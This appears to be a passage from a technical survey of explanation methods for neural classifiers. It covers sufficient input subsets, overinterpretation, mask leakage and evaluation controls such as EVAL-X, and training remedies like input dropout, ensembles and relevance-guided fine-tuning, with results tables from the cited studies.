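Language models can also lose much of their input without changing their output. In *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues recorded how six models continued passages from Wikipedia. They then deleted one token at a time, as long as the model still produced exactly the same continuation. For Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, the passages averaged 39 tokens, and this removed an average of 61% of them. For the other five models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the average was between 54% and 63%.

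Rakotonirina and colleagues report that some shortened passages kept their basic grammar, while many others became telegraphic or looked like lists of unconnected words. One passage ended "appealed to the Government for additional funding, a third", and the model continued it with "of which would come from the Treasury" even after the search had deleted "the Government for". The last token of a passage was by far the hardest to remove.

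The shortened passages kept about 15 tokens on average, many more than the one or two words left by input reduction. The model also had to reproduce several words exactly, which is harder than preserving one of three labels. But the researchers didn't test whether people could still predict the continuation from the shortened passages, so the result is not directly comparable with the human tests on SQuAD and SNLI.

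The shortened prompts in Alfageeh and colleagues' experiment were still recognisable as instructions for the task, and the researchers describe some of them as highly legible. The searches tended to keep the statement of each constraint and the logical expressions, and to remove ordinary prose.

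## Do the subsets show what the classifier used?

A network that recognises a traffic light from a few pixels of sky seems to rely on the sky. Carter and colleagues interpret their results this way, and they want to "faithfully report the features used by a model", whether or not those features make sense to people.

There are good arguments that the subsets show what the classifier used. The pixels in a subset are unaltered, unlike those in an adversarial example. The patterns also work on new photographs. On CIFAR-10.1, a later set of 2,000 test images gathered much as CIFAR-10 was, ResNet18 classified 88.89% of the full images correctly, and 89.35% when it received only the chosen 5% of their pixels. If a network does decide from scattered pixels, a faithful explanation has to show scattered pixels. A method that prefers sensible-looking explanations could hide the fault and give users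 false confidence.

That last argument is right, but it applies only if the network does decide from those pixels. There are three separate claims here, and they get harder to establish:

1. The subset is sufficient, meaning that the classifier reaches the same decision when stand-ins replace everything else.
2. The dataset contains the signal, meaning that the values of these pixels predict the class in new photographs, for other classifiers too.
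3. The classifier relied on the subset when it classified the complete photograph.

The search checks sufficiency directly, by running the classifier on the subset. Neither of the other claims follows from it.

### Subsets for any label

In *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022) ran the gradient-based search on a vision transformer, using four random ImageNet photographs and five labels picked at random: gibbon, black widow, common iguana, shovel and Australian terrier. For all 20 combinations, the search found a set of pixels on which the network gave the label more than 90% confidence. They conclude that the search resembles an adversarial attack, and that the pixels it returns are not necessarily the ones behind the original decision.

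The search succeeded for all 20 combinations of four photographs and five labels, which is unlikely to be luck. If it worked for only half of all combinations, and these 20 were independent, the chance of 20 successes would be about one in a million. But 20 combinations are too few to estimate how often the search would succeed.

A better reply is that these sets of pixels are not SISs. An SIS exists only if the whole input meets the threshold, so a photograph that the network doesn't classify as a shovel has no SIS for "shovel". Carter and colleagues searched only for the predicted class, on photographs the network already classified with high confidence, so their subsets at least agree with the decision on the whole photograph.

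This rules out the absurd explanations, but the reason for doubt remains. If the search can find a confident fragment for a label that the network rejected, it could probably find one for the predicted label even if the network didn't rely on those pixels, so finding one is weak evidence of reliance. Fragment size might be better evidence if random labels needed many more pixels than the predicted one, but Chefer and colleagues don't report sizes.

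Leaving the kept pixels unaltered also matters less than it seems, because choosing which ones to keep can create a new pattern. In the same way, someone can black out most of a newspaper page and leave a sentence that no journalist wrote. There are more than 10⁸⁶ ways to keep 51 of the 1,024 pixels in a small photograph, and the search looks for one that keeps the score high.

Other methods that search over masks have the same problem. According to *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, optimising an input without constraints inevitably leads to unnatural inputs, on which networks behave unpredictably.

 

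That 2025 paper therefore adds constraints to its own search that the SIS search lacks. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes a search for the smallest mask that most reduces a network's score. On a photograph of a maypole, the mask left the maypole visible and created artefacts in the sky instead.

Chefer and colleagues object to sufficient subsets as evidence, but they do not deny that classifiers misuse backgrounds. Using a different kind of explanation, they attribute one network's classification of a lemon as a golf ball to the grass behind the lemon.

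### A sufficient bit that made no difference

The 11-bit selector shows how a subset can be sufficient but irrelevant. Its three address bits pick one of eight data bits as the output. Suppose the address is 101, data bits 0 and 5 are 1, the other data bits are 0, and masking sets a bit to 0.

| Bits kept | Address after masking | Data bit selected | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 101 | 5 | 1 |
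| None | 000 | 0 | 0 |
| Data bit 0 | 000 | 0 | 1 |
| Data bit 5 | 000 | 0 | 0 |
| Both 1s in the address, data bit 5 | 101 | 5 | 1 |

Masking the address made the function look up a different data bit. As a result, data bit 0 is an SIS by itself, even though changing it to 0 in the full input would leave the output at 1. Data bit 5, which supplied the original output, is not sufficient alone.

Backward selection works fairly well on this input. It masks data bit 0 early, because this doesn't change the output, and first returns the subset in the last row. Data bit 0 comes second in the collection. But if all eight data bits are 1 and the program breaks ties by masking address bits first, data bit 0 comes first.

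Data bit 0 would fail the strictest test of sufficiency, because the output is 0 whenever the address is 001 and data bit 1 is 0, whatever the value of data bit 0. This test is rarely possible with photographs, and masking 95% of a photograph could well change how a network treats the remaining pixels.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "control flow features" for features that, like the address bits, determine which other features matter. Its example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient with chest pain has abnormal troponin, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, but if troponin is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. An explanation that listed only the X-ray would omit the troponin result that made the X-ray relevant.

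### What the mask gives away

New networks trained on only the chosen 5% of pixels were 92% to 95% accurate, which is the best evidence that the dataset contains the signal. But a masked photograph contains the positions of the kept pixels as well as their values. The search chose those positions to support the first network's prediction, so a new network might learn to infer that prediction from the positions, a problem called mask leakage.

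In an extreme case, Jethani and colleagues used the L2X method to train two networks together, a selector and a predictor, on handwritten digits. The selector received the whole image and chose a single pixel. The predictor received only that pixel and identified the digit with 96.0% accuracy. The value of one pixel can't identify a digit, so the selector must have classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

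*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The label is the sum of two independent bits, and a selector determines which bits to show.

| Input | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | The first bit is 1 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | The second bit is 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | The second bit is 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |

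The selector hides 62.5% of the bits on average, but anyone who knows its rule can recover the label every time. Someone who doesn't know the rule and sees only that the first bit is 1 can't tell whether the label is 1 or 2.

Oosterhuis and colleagues say that a selector has label leakage if

p(y | x_S) ≠ p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

for some possible selection, where y is the label. In other words, the choice of features reveals something about the label that their values do not. Feature leakage is the same thing for the values of the masked features. They prove that a selector has neither kind of leakage exactly when its probability of choosing S depends only on the values in S.

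Backward selection does not meet this condition. With the earlier score max(0.9·x₁·x₂, 0.8·x₃), yes/no features and a threshold of 0.7, the search returns {1, 2} first if all the features are 1. It returns {3} first only if x₁ or x₂ is 0. Anyone who sees {3} returned first can therefore infer that x₁ or x₂ is 0, even though the subset includes neither feature.

Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, define label leakage differently. In their definition, it occurs when the chosen features predict the label better than the whole input does. This can happen if a method leaves out contrary evidence. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge note includes "pt denies chest pain". If an explanation omits "denies", the chance may appear to be 80%.

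That kind of leakage requires access to the true label. Carter and colleagues avoided it by searching for the predicted class, so the pixels would not reveal the right answer for photographs the first network got wrong. But the 2023 paper proves that explanations of a predicted class can still make that class look more likely than it is. The prediction can also leak through the positions of the pixels. A new network that learned to infer ResNet18's predictions from the masks alone would be about 95% accurate.

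### How much can a mask reveal?

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, separate the two kinds of information mathematically. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked image. The mutual information I(x′; C) measures how much the masked image reveals about the class, and it limits how accurate a retrained network can be. It splits into three terms:

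I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The feature information, I(x′; C | M), is what the image adds when the mask is already known. The mask information, I(M; C), is what the mask provides on its own. The subtracted term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask would add if the masked image were already known.

Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or right, with both equally likely, and the mask covers exactly that object on a plain background. The visible pixels are all the same, so the feature information is zero. The mask reveals the side, which is one bit. If the mask has its own colour, its outline is visible in the image, so the mitigator is also zero. A retrained network could then be right every time even though the mask hides the object completely.

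To measure the leakage, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on masks for CIFAR-10 images, without the pixel values. The masks came from eight versions of two heatmap methods, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with the most revealing masks, compared with 85% on full images. When they filled masked pixels with the average colour, a small network could identify the filled pixels with almost no errors, so the mitigator was close to zero.

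The SIS experiments used the same dataset and the same kind of filling, so a network could extract information from those masks too. The 80% figure comes from heatmap masks, though. SIS masks might reveal less because their pixels are more scattered, or more because the search keeps pixels specifically to support one class.

Leakage also weakens the comparison with random pixels, on which new networks were only 50% to 54% accurate. The positions of the chosen pixels might contain information about the class, which random positions don't. The gap of about 40 points could therefore come from the pixel values, their positions, or both.

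The new networks have poor accuracy on full photographs, which fits the leakage explanation because full photographs have no mask for the networks to use. The supplement from Carter and colleagues also has results for networks trained on random pixels and networks trained with augmentation, which randomly crops and flips the training images.

| Network | Trained on chosen 5% | Trained on random 5% | Chosen 5%, augmented | Random 5%, augmented |
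|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 21.0% | 38.7% | 10.9% | 37.1% |
| ResNet18 | 20.9% | 26.1% | 11.8% | 21.0% |
| VGG16 | 41.6% | 25.7% | 14.3% | 27.6% |

With augmentation, the networks trained on chosen pixels did little better than chance on full photographs, although they were 91% to 95% accurate on masked ones. The networks trained on random pixels had to learn from the pixel values, and what they learned carried over better to full photographs, except for VGG16 without augmentation. None of these networks was trained on full photographs, so the result is suggestive at best. The chosen pixels might contain genuine patterns that are hard to detect among the other 95% of pixels.

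Mask leakage can't explain why the original networks recognised their own subsets, because they had never trained on masked photographs and so couldn't have learned a code. It therefore doesn't affect the claim of sufficiency, but it does undermine the retraining result as evidence that the dataset contains the signal. The random-pixel result still shows that 5% of the pixels contain some information about the class, but it doesn't show that the meaningless-looking fragments contain nearly all of it.

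### Which test would settle it?

The simplest control is to train a network on the SIS masks alone, as Rong and colleagues did with heatmap masks. If its accuracy were near 10%, the positions would contain almost no information about the prediction. High accuracy would show that a network can recover the prediction from the mask, but not that Carter and colleagues' new networks did so.

A more decisive control is EVAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues proposed in 2021. It trains an evaluator on randomly masked images, then tests it on the chosen pixels. The training masks are unrelated to the images, so the evaluator can't learn to predict the class from which positions were chosen. If it classifies the chosen pixels correctly, it must be using their values.

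EVAL-X keeps each feature with probability one half during training. In a small photograph, this leaves about 512 pixels visible and almost never as few as 51, so an evaluator for SIS would need much sparser masks. Carter and colleagues had already trained suitable networks on a random 5% of the pixels. They report how those networks did on random pixels and full photographs, but not on the chosen pixels. Accuracy near 90% on the chosen pixels would be good evidence that their values carry a real signal, while accuracy near 50% would suggest that the rest came from the pixels' positions or from patterns that only the original network responds to.

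The studies of leakage tested other explanation methods, and nobody seems to have published either control for SIS pixels.

Passing EVAL-X would not be conclusive. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes ways to encode a prediction in the choice of words without EVAL-X detecting it. One way is to choose words that appear much more often in texts with the predicted label. On film reviews, ten such words were enough for an accuracy of 83.7%, above the cut-off for detection. One-sided evidence can also mislead an evaluator, because a note without the word "denies" looks the same whether a random mask or a biased search removed it.

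Another approach is to make the mask hard to detect. Rong and colleagues fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. This made it much harder for a network to tell which pixels were filled. It also made rankings of heatmap methods more consistent. The correlation between rankings from removing the most important pixels first and rankings from removing the least important first rose from −0.01 to 0.61. But with only 5% of the pixels left, as in the SIS experiments, most missing pixels have no visible neighbours, and the smooth areas between the kept pixels could reveal the mask.

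One could also keep the values and change their positions. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) did this for systems that send only a few selected values to a server, where an attacker might use them to reconstruct the input. The positions alone accounted for most of the leakage, and the same values at random positions revealed almost nothing. But moving the pixels of a photograph would also destroy any genuine pattern they formed, so poor accuracy on the rearranged pixels would be hard to interpret.

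### Many subsets for one decision

Even if the signal is real, a classifier may have many sufficient subsets for one decision, and the search returns only some of them. The pixels in ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom edge until Carter and colleagues broke ties at random. Ties are likely when a network is so confident that the computer rounds several scores to exactly 1. The gradient-based search gave a different map, with most pixels near the edges.

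Carter and colleagues reply that both maps accurately show what is sufficient, and that both searches found subsets people can't interpret. This is a good defence of their claim of overinterpretation, as they define it, because one meaningless fragment is enough to show that the network can be confident without meaningful evidence. It doesn't support conclusions about which parts of an image the network used. For CIFAR-10, they also kept only one subset per photograph, so the results don't show whether the same photograph had other subsets that a person would recognise.

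One response is to look for all the minimal subsets. Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, train a program to propose many sets at once, using only a yes or no answer about whether each one is sufficient. They assume that adding features never breaks sufficiency, so if a set is sufficient, every larger set containing it is too. They credit each proposal for the sets that it alone in the batch shows to be sufficient.

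Suppose there are four features, a to d, and the program proposes the sufficient sets {a, b}, {a, b, c} and {c, d}. If all 16 possible sets count equally, {a, b} earns 2/16 and {c, d} earns 3/16. The set {a, b, c} earns nothing, because {a, b} already guarantees everything it does. The program therefore learns to drop unnecessary features and look for other sufficient sets.

On logical formulas with 14 variables and an average of 18.1 minimal sets, the method found 67% of the sets, compared with 24% for the best rival methods. Tsui and colleagues also applied it to the internal components of the language model Qwen3-1.7B, to find small groups that preserve its behaviour on exam questions. For one subject, the method found 14 groups. Together they used 189 components, but only seven appeared in every group. Someone who found only one group might have thought all its components were essential.

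The experiments did not include pixels or words. The assumption about adding features can fail for masked inputs, as it does for the selector when the first address bit is added to data bit 0. The assumption can also fail in the language-model experiment, where Tsui and colleagues checked only that no single component could be dropped.

Sometimes we only need to know whether a particular feature belongs to any minimal set. *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers* (2022) answers this with logical formulas, under the strict test in which the other features can take any value. In its example, one minimal set behind a decision about an applicant, Ella, includes her sex, which shows that the classifier is biased. A search that returned a different minimal set would have missed the bias.

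Even a complete family of minimal subsets doesn't show which subset the classifier relied on. The selector input has exactly two minimal subsets under the zero mask: data bit 0, and the two address bits with data bit 5. The list doesn't show that only the second subset produced the output.

### Testing reliance on the full input

To find out whether a classifier relied on a subset, one has to change that subset and nothing else. For the selector, changing data bit 5 reverses the output, while changing data bit 0 has no effect. In the beer reviews, masking a word from an SIS in the full text lowered the score far more than masking a word outside it. This is some evidence that the network relied on the words in the SIS.

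Carter and colleagues do not report the same test for photographs, though it would be easy to run. A typical SIS on CIFAR-10 has only about 24 pixels, so masking it would leave almost 98% of the photograph intact, and the resulting image would be much more like the training data than the SIS alone is. If the network's confidence stayed the same, it could reach the decision without those pixels, and calling them the basis for the decision would be misleading. Masking the same number of random pixels would provide a control for the effect of masking itself.

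A large fall in confidence when a subset's pixels are masked would be good evidence that the classifier relied on them, but unchanged confidence would not rule out that they played a part. If two regions are each enough for the decision alone, the test would have to mask them separately and together. Even these tests may not single out one subset, because every pixel can affect a dense network's calculation and several regions may contribute to the same decision.

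## Can training make the subsets more meaningful?

Standard training teaches a classifier to label complete inputs correctly. It includes no inputs without an answer, so the classifier is not trained to express uncertainty. Feng and colleagues blame this for the confident answers their networks gave to one-word questions, and they changed the training to try to prevent them. Other researchers have combined several networks, hidden pixels at random or steered networks towards the main object in a photograph. They disagree about whether the sufficient subsets should get larger or smaller.

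### Rewarding uncertainty on fragments

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on every training example and collected the shortest versions that kept the predicted label. They then trained the existing network further to maximise

Σ log f(y | x) + λ Σ H(f(y | x̃))

The first sum covers complete inputs x with their correct labels y, as in ordinary training. The second covers the shortened inputs x̃. H is the entropy of the network's output, which is highest when every label gets the same probability. λ sets the balance between the two sums. Given only the word "did", the network now does best by spreading its confidence over all possible answers.

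They then ran input reduction again on the new networks:

| Task | Words left before | Words left after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 77.41% | 78.03% |
| SNLI | 1.50 | 2.20 | 85.71% | 85.72% |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 61.61% | 61.54% |

Accuracy on complete inputs hardly changed, and the reduced inputs got longer. The question about Astor's money, which had shrunk to "did", shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the network's confidence in its answer fell from 0.91 to 0.52. As a control, Feng and colleagues trained networks on inputs cut to the same lengths by deleting random words. This didn't make the reduced inputs longer, so the effect depends on training with the particular fragments that had fooled the network.

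They also repeated both tests with crowd workers. The table shows the new results on reduced inputs and the change, in points, from the networks without this training.

| Task | New human score | Change | New preference over random words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 51.61 | +19.89 | 62.75% | +9.05 |
| SNLI, follows | 32.37 | +4.71 | 50.62% | +8.31 |
| SNLI, neither | 50.50 | −2.16 | 58.94% | +8.30 |
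| SNLI, contradicts | 63.90 | +3.30 | 56.92% | +7.05 |
| VQA | 51.85 | +11.25 | 61.88% | +0.28 |

Human scores rose in four of the five rows, but longer inputs would probably help people even if the extra words were random. The preference test is better evidence because it compares inputs of equal length. Preference for the reduced inputs rose by 7 to 9 points on SQuAD and SNLI and barely changed on VQA, so the kept words became somewhat more meaningful, at least on two of the three tasks. But people still scored 51.61 on the new reduced SQuAD questions, compared with 80.58 on complete ones, while the network gave the same answers to both.

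Adjusting a network's confidence after training would not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues point out that the usual correction fits one setting to the whole range of confidence values, so it can't adjust confidence on the fragments separately.

### Ensembles and hidden pixels

Carter and colleagues tried two remedies on CIFAR-10. One was an ensemble, which averages the class scores of several separately trained networks. They built a five-network ensemble for each of their three designs and another from all 15 networks. The ensembles were more accurate than single networks and had larger sufficient subsets. For ResNet18, accuracy rose from 95.17% to 96.07% on ordinary test images and from 75.08% to 77.00% on damaged ones.

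They conjecture that both improvements have the same cause. A subset that is sufficient for one network is rarely sufficient for another, so the networks seem to respond to different signals. An ensemble would then need several of these signals at once to be confident.

To see how this could work, suppose there are two classes, and a network's confidence is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the score of the predicted class minus that of the other. A fragment that gives one network a d of 10 makes it more than 99.99% confident. If the other four networks in an ensemble have a d of 0, the average d is 2 and the ensemble is only 88% confident. Adding a fragment that gives a second network a d of 10 raises the ensemble's confidence to 98.2%, and adding one for a third network takes it past a threshold of 99%. The ensemble's subset is then about three times as large as the single network's. But if each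 fragment is meaningless to people, the three together may be meaningless too.

The other remedy was input dropout, which sets each pixel to zero with probability 0.2 during both training and testing. This also enlarged the subsets. Carter and colleagues suggest that it disrupts the fragile patterns behind overinterpretation, since any particular few pixels may be hidden.

| Network | Ordinary images, standard training | Ordinary images, dropout | Damaged images, standard training | Damaged images, dropout |
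|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.52% | 91.02% | 69.44% | 75.46% |
| ResNet18 | 95.17% | 94.15% | 75.08% | 80.35% |
| VGG16 | 93.69% | 91.09% | 74.14% | 80.43% |

Dropout lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points on ordinary images and raised it by 5.3 to 6.3 points on damaged ones. That is worthwhile if the network will have to handle poor images. It is less clear that dropout gave the network better reasons for its decisions. Some of the damage is noise in individual pixels, which is similar to what dropout does, so some of the gain may just come from training on similar images.

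Carter and colleagues recommend ensembles or input dropout for high-stakes uses, but they describe both as partial remedies that do not replace better training data. If a meaningless pattern predicts the class throughout a dataset, a network that learns it will score well.

### Steering the network towards the object

Chefer and colleagues used information that the other methods lack, namely where the object is. They start with a trained vision transformer and compute a relevance map, which estimates how much each part of the image contributed to the decision. They then fine-tune the network with a loss made of three terms:

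- a background term, which penalises relevance outside the object
- a foreground term, which penalises low relevance inside it
- a classification term, which rewards confidence in the class that the network already predicts

The combined loss is

L = 0.8·(2·L_background + 0.3·L_foreground) + 0.2·L_classification

The foreground term has a small weight because it pushes the relevance of every object pixel towards the maximum, and a network should still be able to focus on distinctive parts. Without the classification term, the relevance maps resembled the outlines of the objects, but accuracy collapsed.

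The fine-tuning used only 1,500 photographs, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. The object outlines came either from people or from an automatic method. These are the average changes in accuracy, in percentage points, over seven networks:

| Test images | Outlines drawn by people | Automatic outlines |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that mislead classifiers) | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | +5.0 | +5.0 |
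| ImageNet-R (art, sculptures and other renditions) | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 |
| ImageNet validation set | −0.8 | −0.5 |

The gains were largest on photographs where the usual background is a poor guide, and small on sketches, which often have no background. We would expect this if the networks now relied less on backgrounds. We would also expect the drop in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where backgrounds help. Accuracy on the hardest images was still low, with one standard transformer rising from 16.0% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A.

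The relevance maps also matched the objects better after fine-tuning, but this is weaker evidence because the training directly rewarded that match. A network's map might change without any change in what the network relies on. The accuracy gains suggest that fine-tuning changed both.

Chefer and colleagues measured robustness rather than subset size because their search had found confident fragments for arbitrary labels. Size might also have been misleading because the classification term raises the network's confidence, which could make it easier for a small fragment to reach a fixed threshold even if the network had come to rely more on the object.

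### Training for short explanations

The networks in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* output a sufficient subset along with each prediction, and their training penalises large subsets. For text, this training reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. It takes about twice as much computation as usual, because each input goes through the network twice.

The trained network's subsets were sometimes larger than those from an SIS search on a standard network. On SNLI, they contained 39% of the input, compared with 12.7% for SIS, but they preserved the prediction 95.9% of the time when a mask token replaced the other words, compared with 49.3% for SIS. On CIFAR-10, they contained 13.0% of the image, compared with 0.87% for SIS.

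The replacement used in training affected which words the network kept. For one negative film review, a network trained with the mask token kept single words such as "off" and "Don't". A network trained with random replacements kept longer phrases, including "really hard" and "wandering off the tv". The phrases look more like reasons, perhaps because random words around an isolated word can change its meaning. But this is one example, and the researchers did not test whether readers found either kind more useful.

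*Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (Bassan, Gur and colleagues, 2025) applies the same training to LSTMs that predict the next step in a business process, such as a loan application or a support ticket. The training did not reduce predictive performance, and the explanations were sufficient more often than anchors and much faster to produce. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026) trains small language models to find minimal sufficient reasons for decisions they are given, rather than for their own.

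### Is a larger subset a better one?

Carter and colleagues want larger subsets because they treat size as a measure of meaning. If a network needs more of a photograph to become confident, that part is more likely to contain something a person would recognise. Bassan and colleagues want smaller subsets because there is less to read, and they cite a "widely held belief" that smaller subsets are easier to interpret. These aims can conflict, since the smallest subset may make the least sense to a person.

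The evidence that subset size measures how meaningful a subset is comes from the four volunteers who classified masked photographs. Their accuracy was closely related to the share of pixels they saw (R² = 0.94). But each larger set of pixels contained the smaller set for the same photograph, so the test shows only that people do better when they see more of a picture, not that a network with larger subsets relies on more meaningful evidence than another network. When discussing errors, Carter and colleagues avoid comparing subset sizes between networks because the networks' confidence values are not comparable, but their case for ensembles and dropout depends on such a comparison.

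A network's subsets can grow without any change in the evidence it responds to. In the two-class example, a fragment with a d of 8 gives a confidence of 99.97%. Halving all the network's scores leaves every prediction the same but lowers the fragment's confidence to 98.2%. If the threshold is 99%, the search would then have to add pixels to reach it.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly!* reports an even plainer case, in which the explanations for handwritten digits settled at half the pixels when the researchers reduced the penalty on size almost to zero. The researchers believe this half was arbitrary, left over from the random settings at the start of training. These explanations were much larger than the others and gave the reader almost no information.

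A better test of an ensemble would show people the same number of pixels from its subsets as from a single network's subsets, as Feng and colleagues did with words. Carter and colleagues do not report such a test.

Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, can make the subsets smaller under a stricter definition of sufficiency. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires the prediction to stay the same under any small change to the pixels outside the subset. For correctly classified digits, the average explanation had 177 pixels with a standard network and 128 with an adversarially trained one. For misclassified digits, the averages were 399 and 311. A pixel has to stay in the explanation if small changes to it could help to reverse the decision, so a large explanation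 is a sign of a fragile decision. A small SIS instead means that the network can do without most of the image.

Even with a fixed mask, a small subset can be interpreted in opposite ways. It may indicate overfitting, but Kelly and colleagues suggest that the very small subsets of some recent image classifiers may also reflect how well those networks handle unfamiliar, mostly masked images.

Shorter explanations are also not necessarily easier to understand. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to classify film reviews from a chosen share of the words. They then showed only those words to crowd workers, who had to guess whether the review was positive or negative. Other workers saw the same number of words chosen at random. The scores below are for negative reviews. They range from 0 to 1 and are lower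 when workers miss negative reviews or label positive ones as negative.

| Share of the review shown | Words chosen by the network | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 |

When people saw only 10% of a review, the network's choice of text helped them no more than a random choice. Its advantage over random grew as they saw more, and their scores levelled off once they saw around 40%. The study covers 100 reviews and one kind of network, so 40% is not a general target, but it shows that a subset that is enough for a network can be too short for a reader.

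In *How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?*, Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano (2024) count sufficient subsets instead of measuring their size. They divide a photograph into patches, remove the least important ones for as long as the predicted class stays the same, and then look for another sufficient subset among the removed patches. A ResNet-101 correctly classified 53.8% of the ImageNet photographs with one subset, 80.8% of those with two and 93.7% of those with ten or more. Networks with more subsets per photograph also tended to be more accurate.

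Kawano and colleagues connect this to a theory that ensembles work because different networks learn different features. A car, for example, can be recognised by its headlights, windows or wheels. The count can be useful for predicting accuracy because it can be computed without correct labels. But it tends to be higher when subsets are small, since small subsets leave more of the photograph free for others. A high count also does not guarantee that the subsets are meaningful, since ten separate patches of sky could each be enough for "traffic light".
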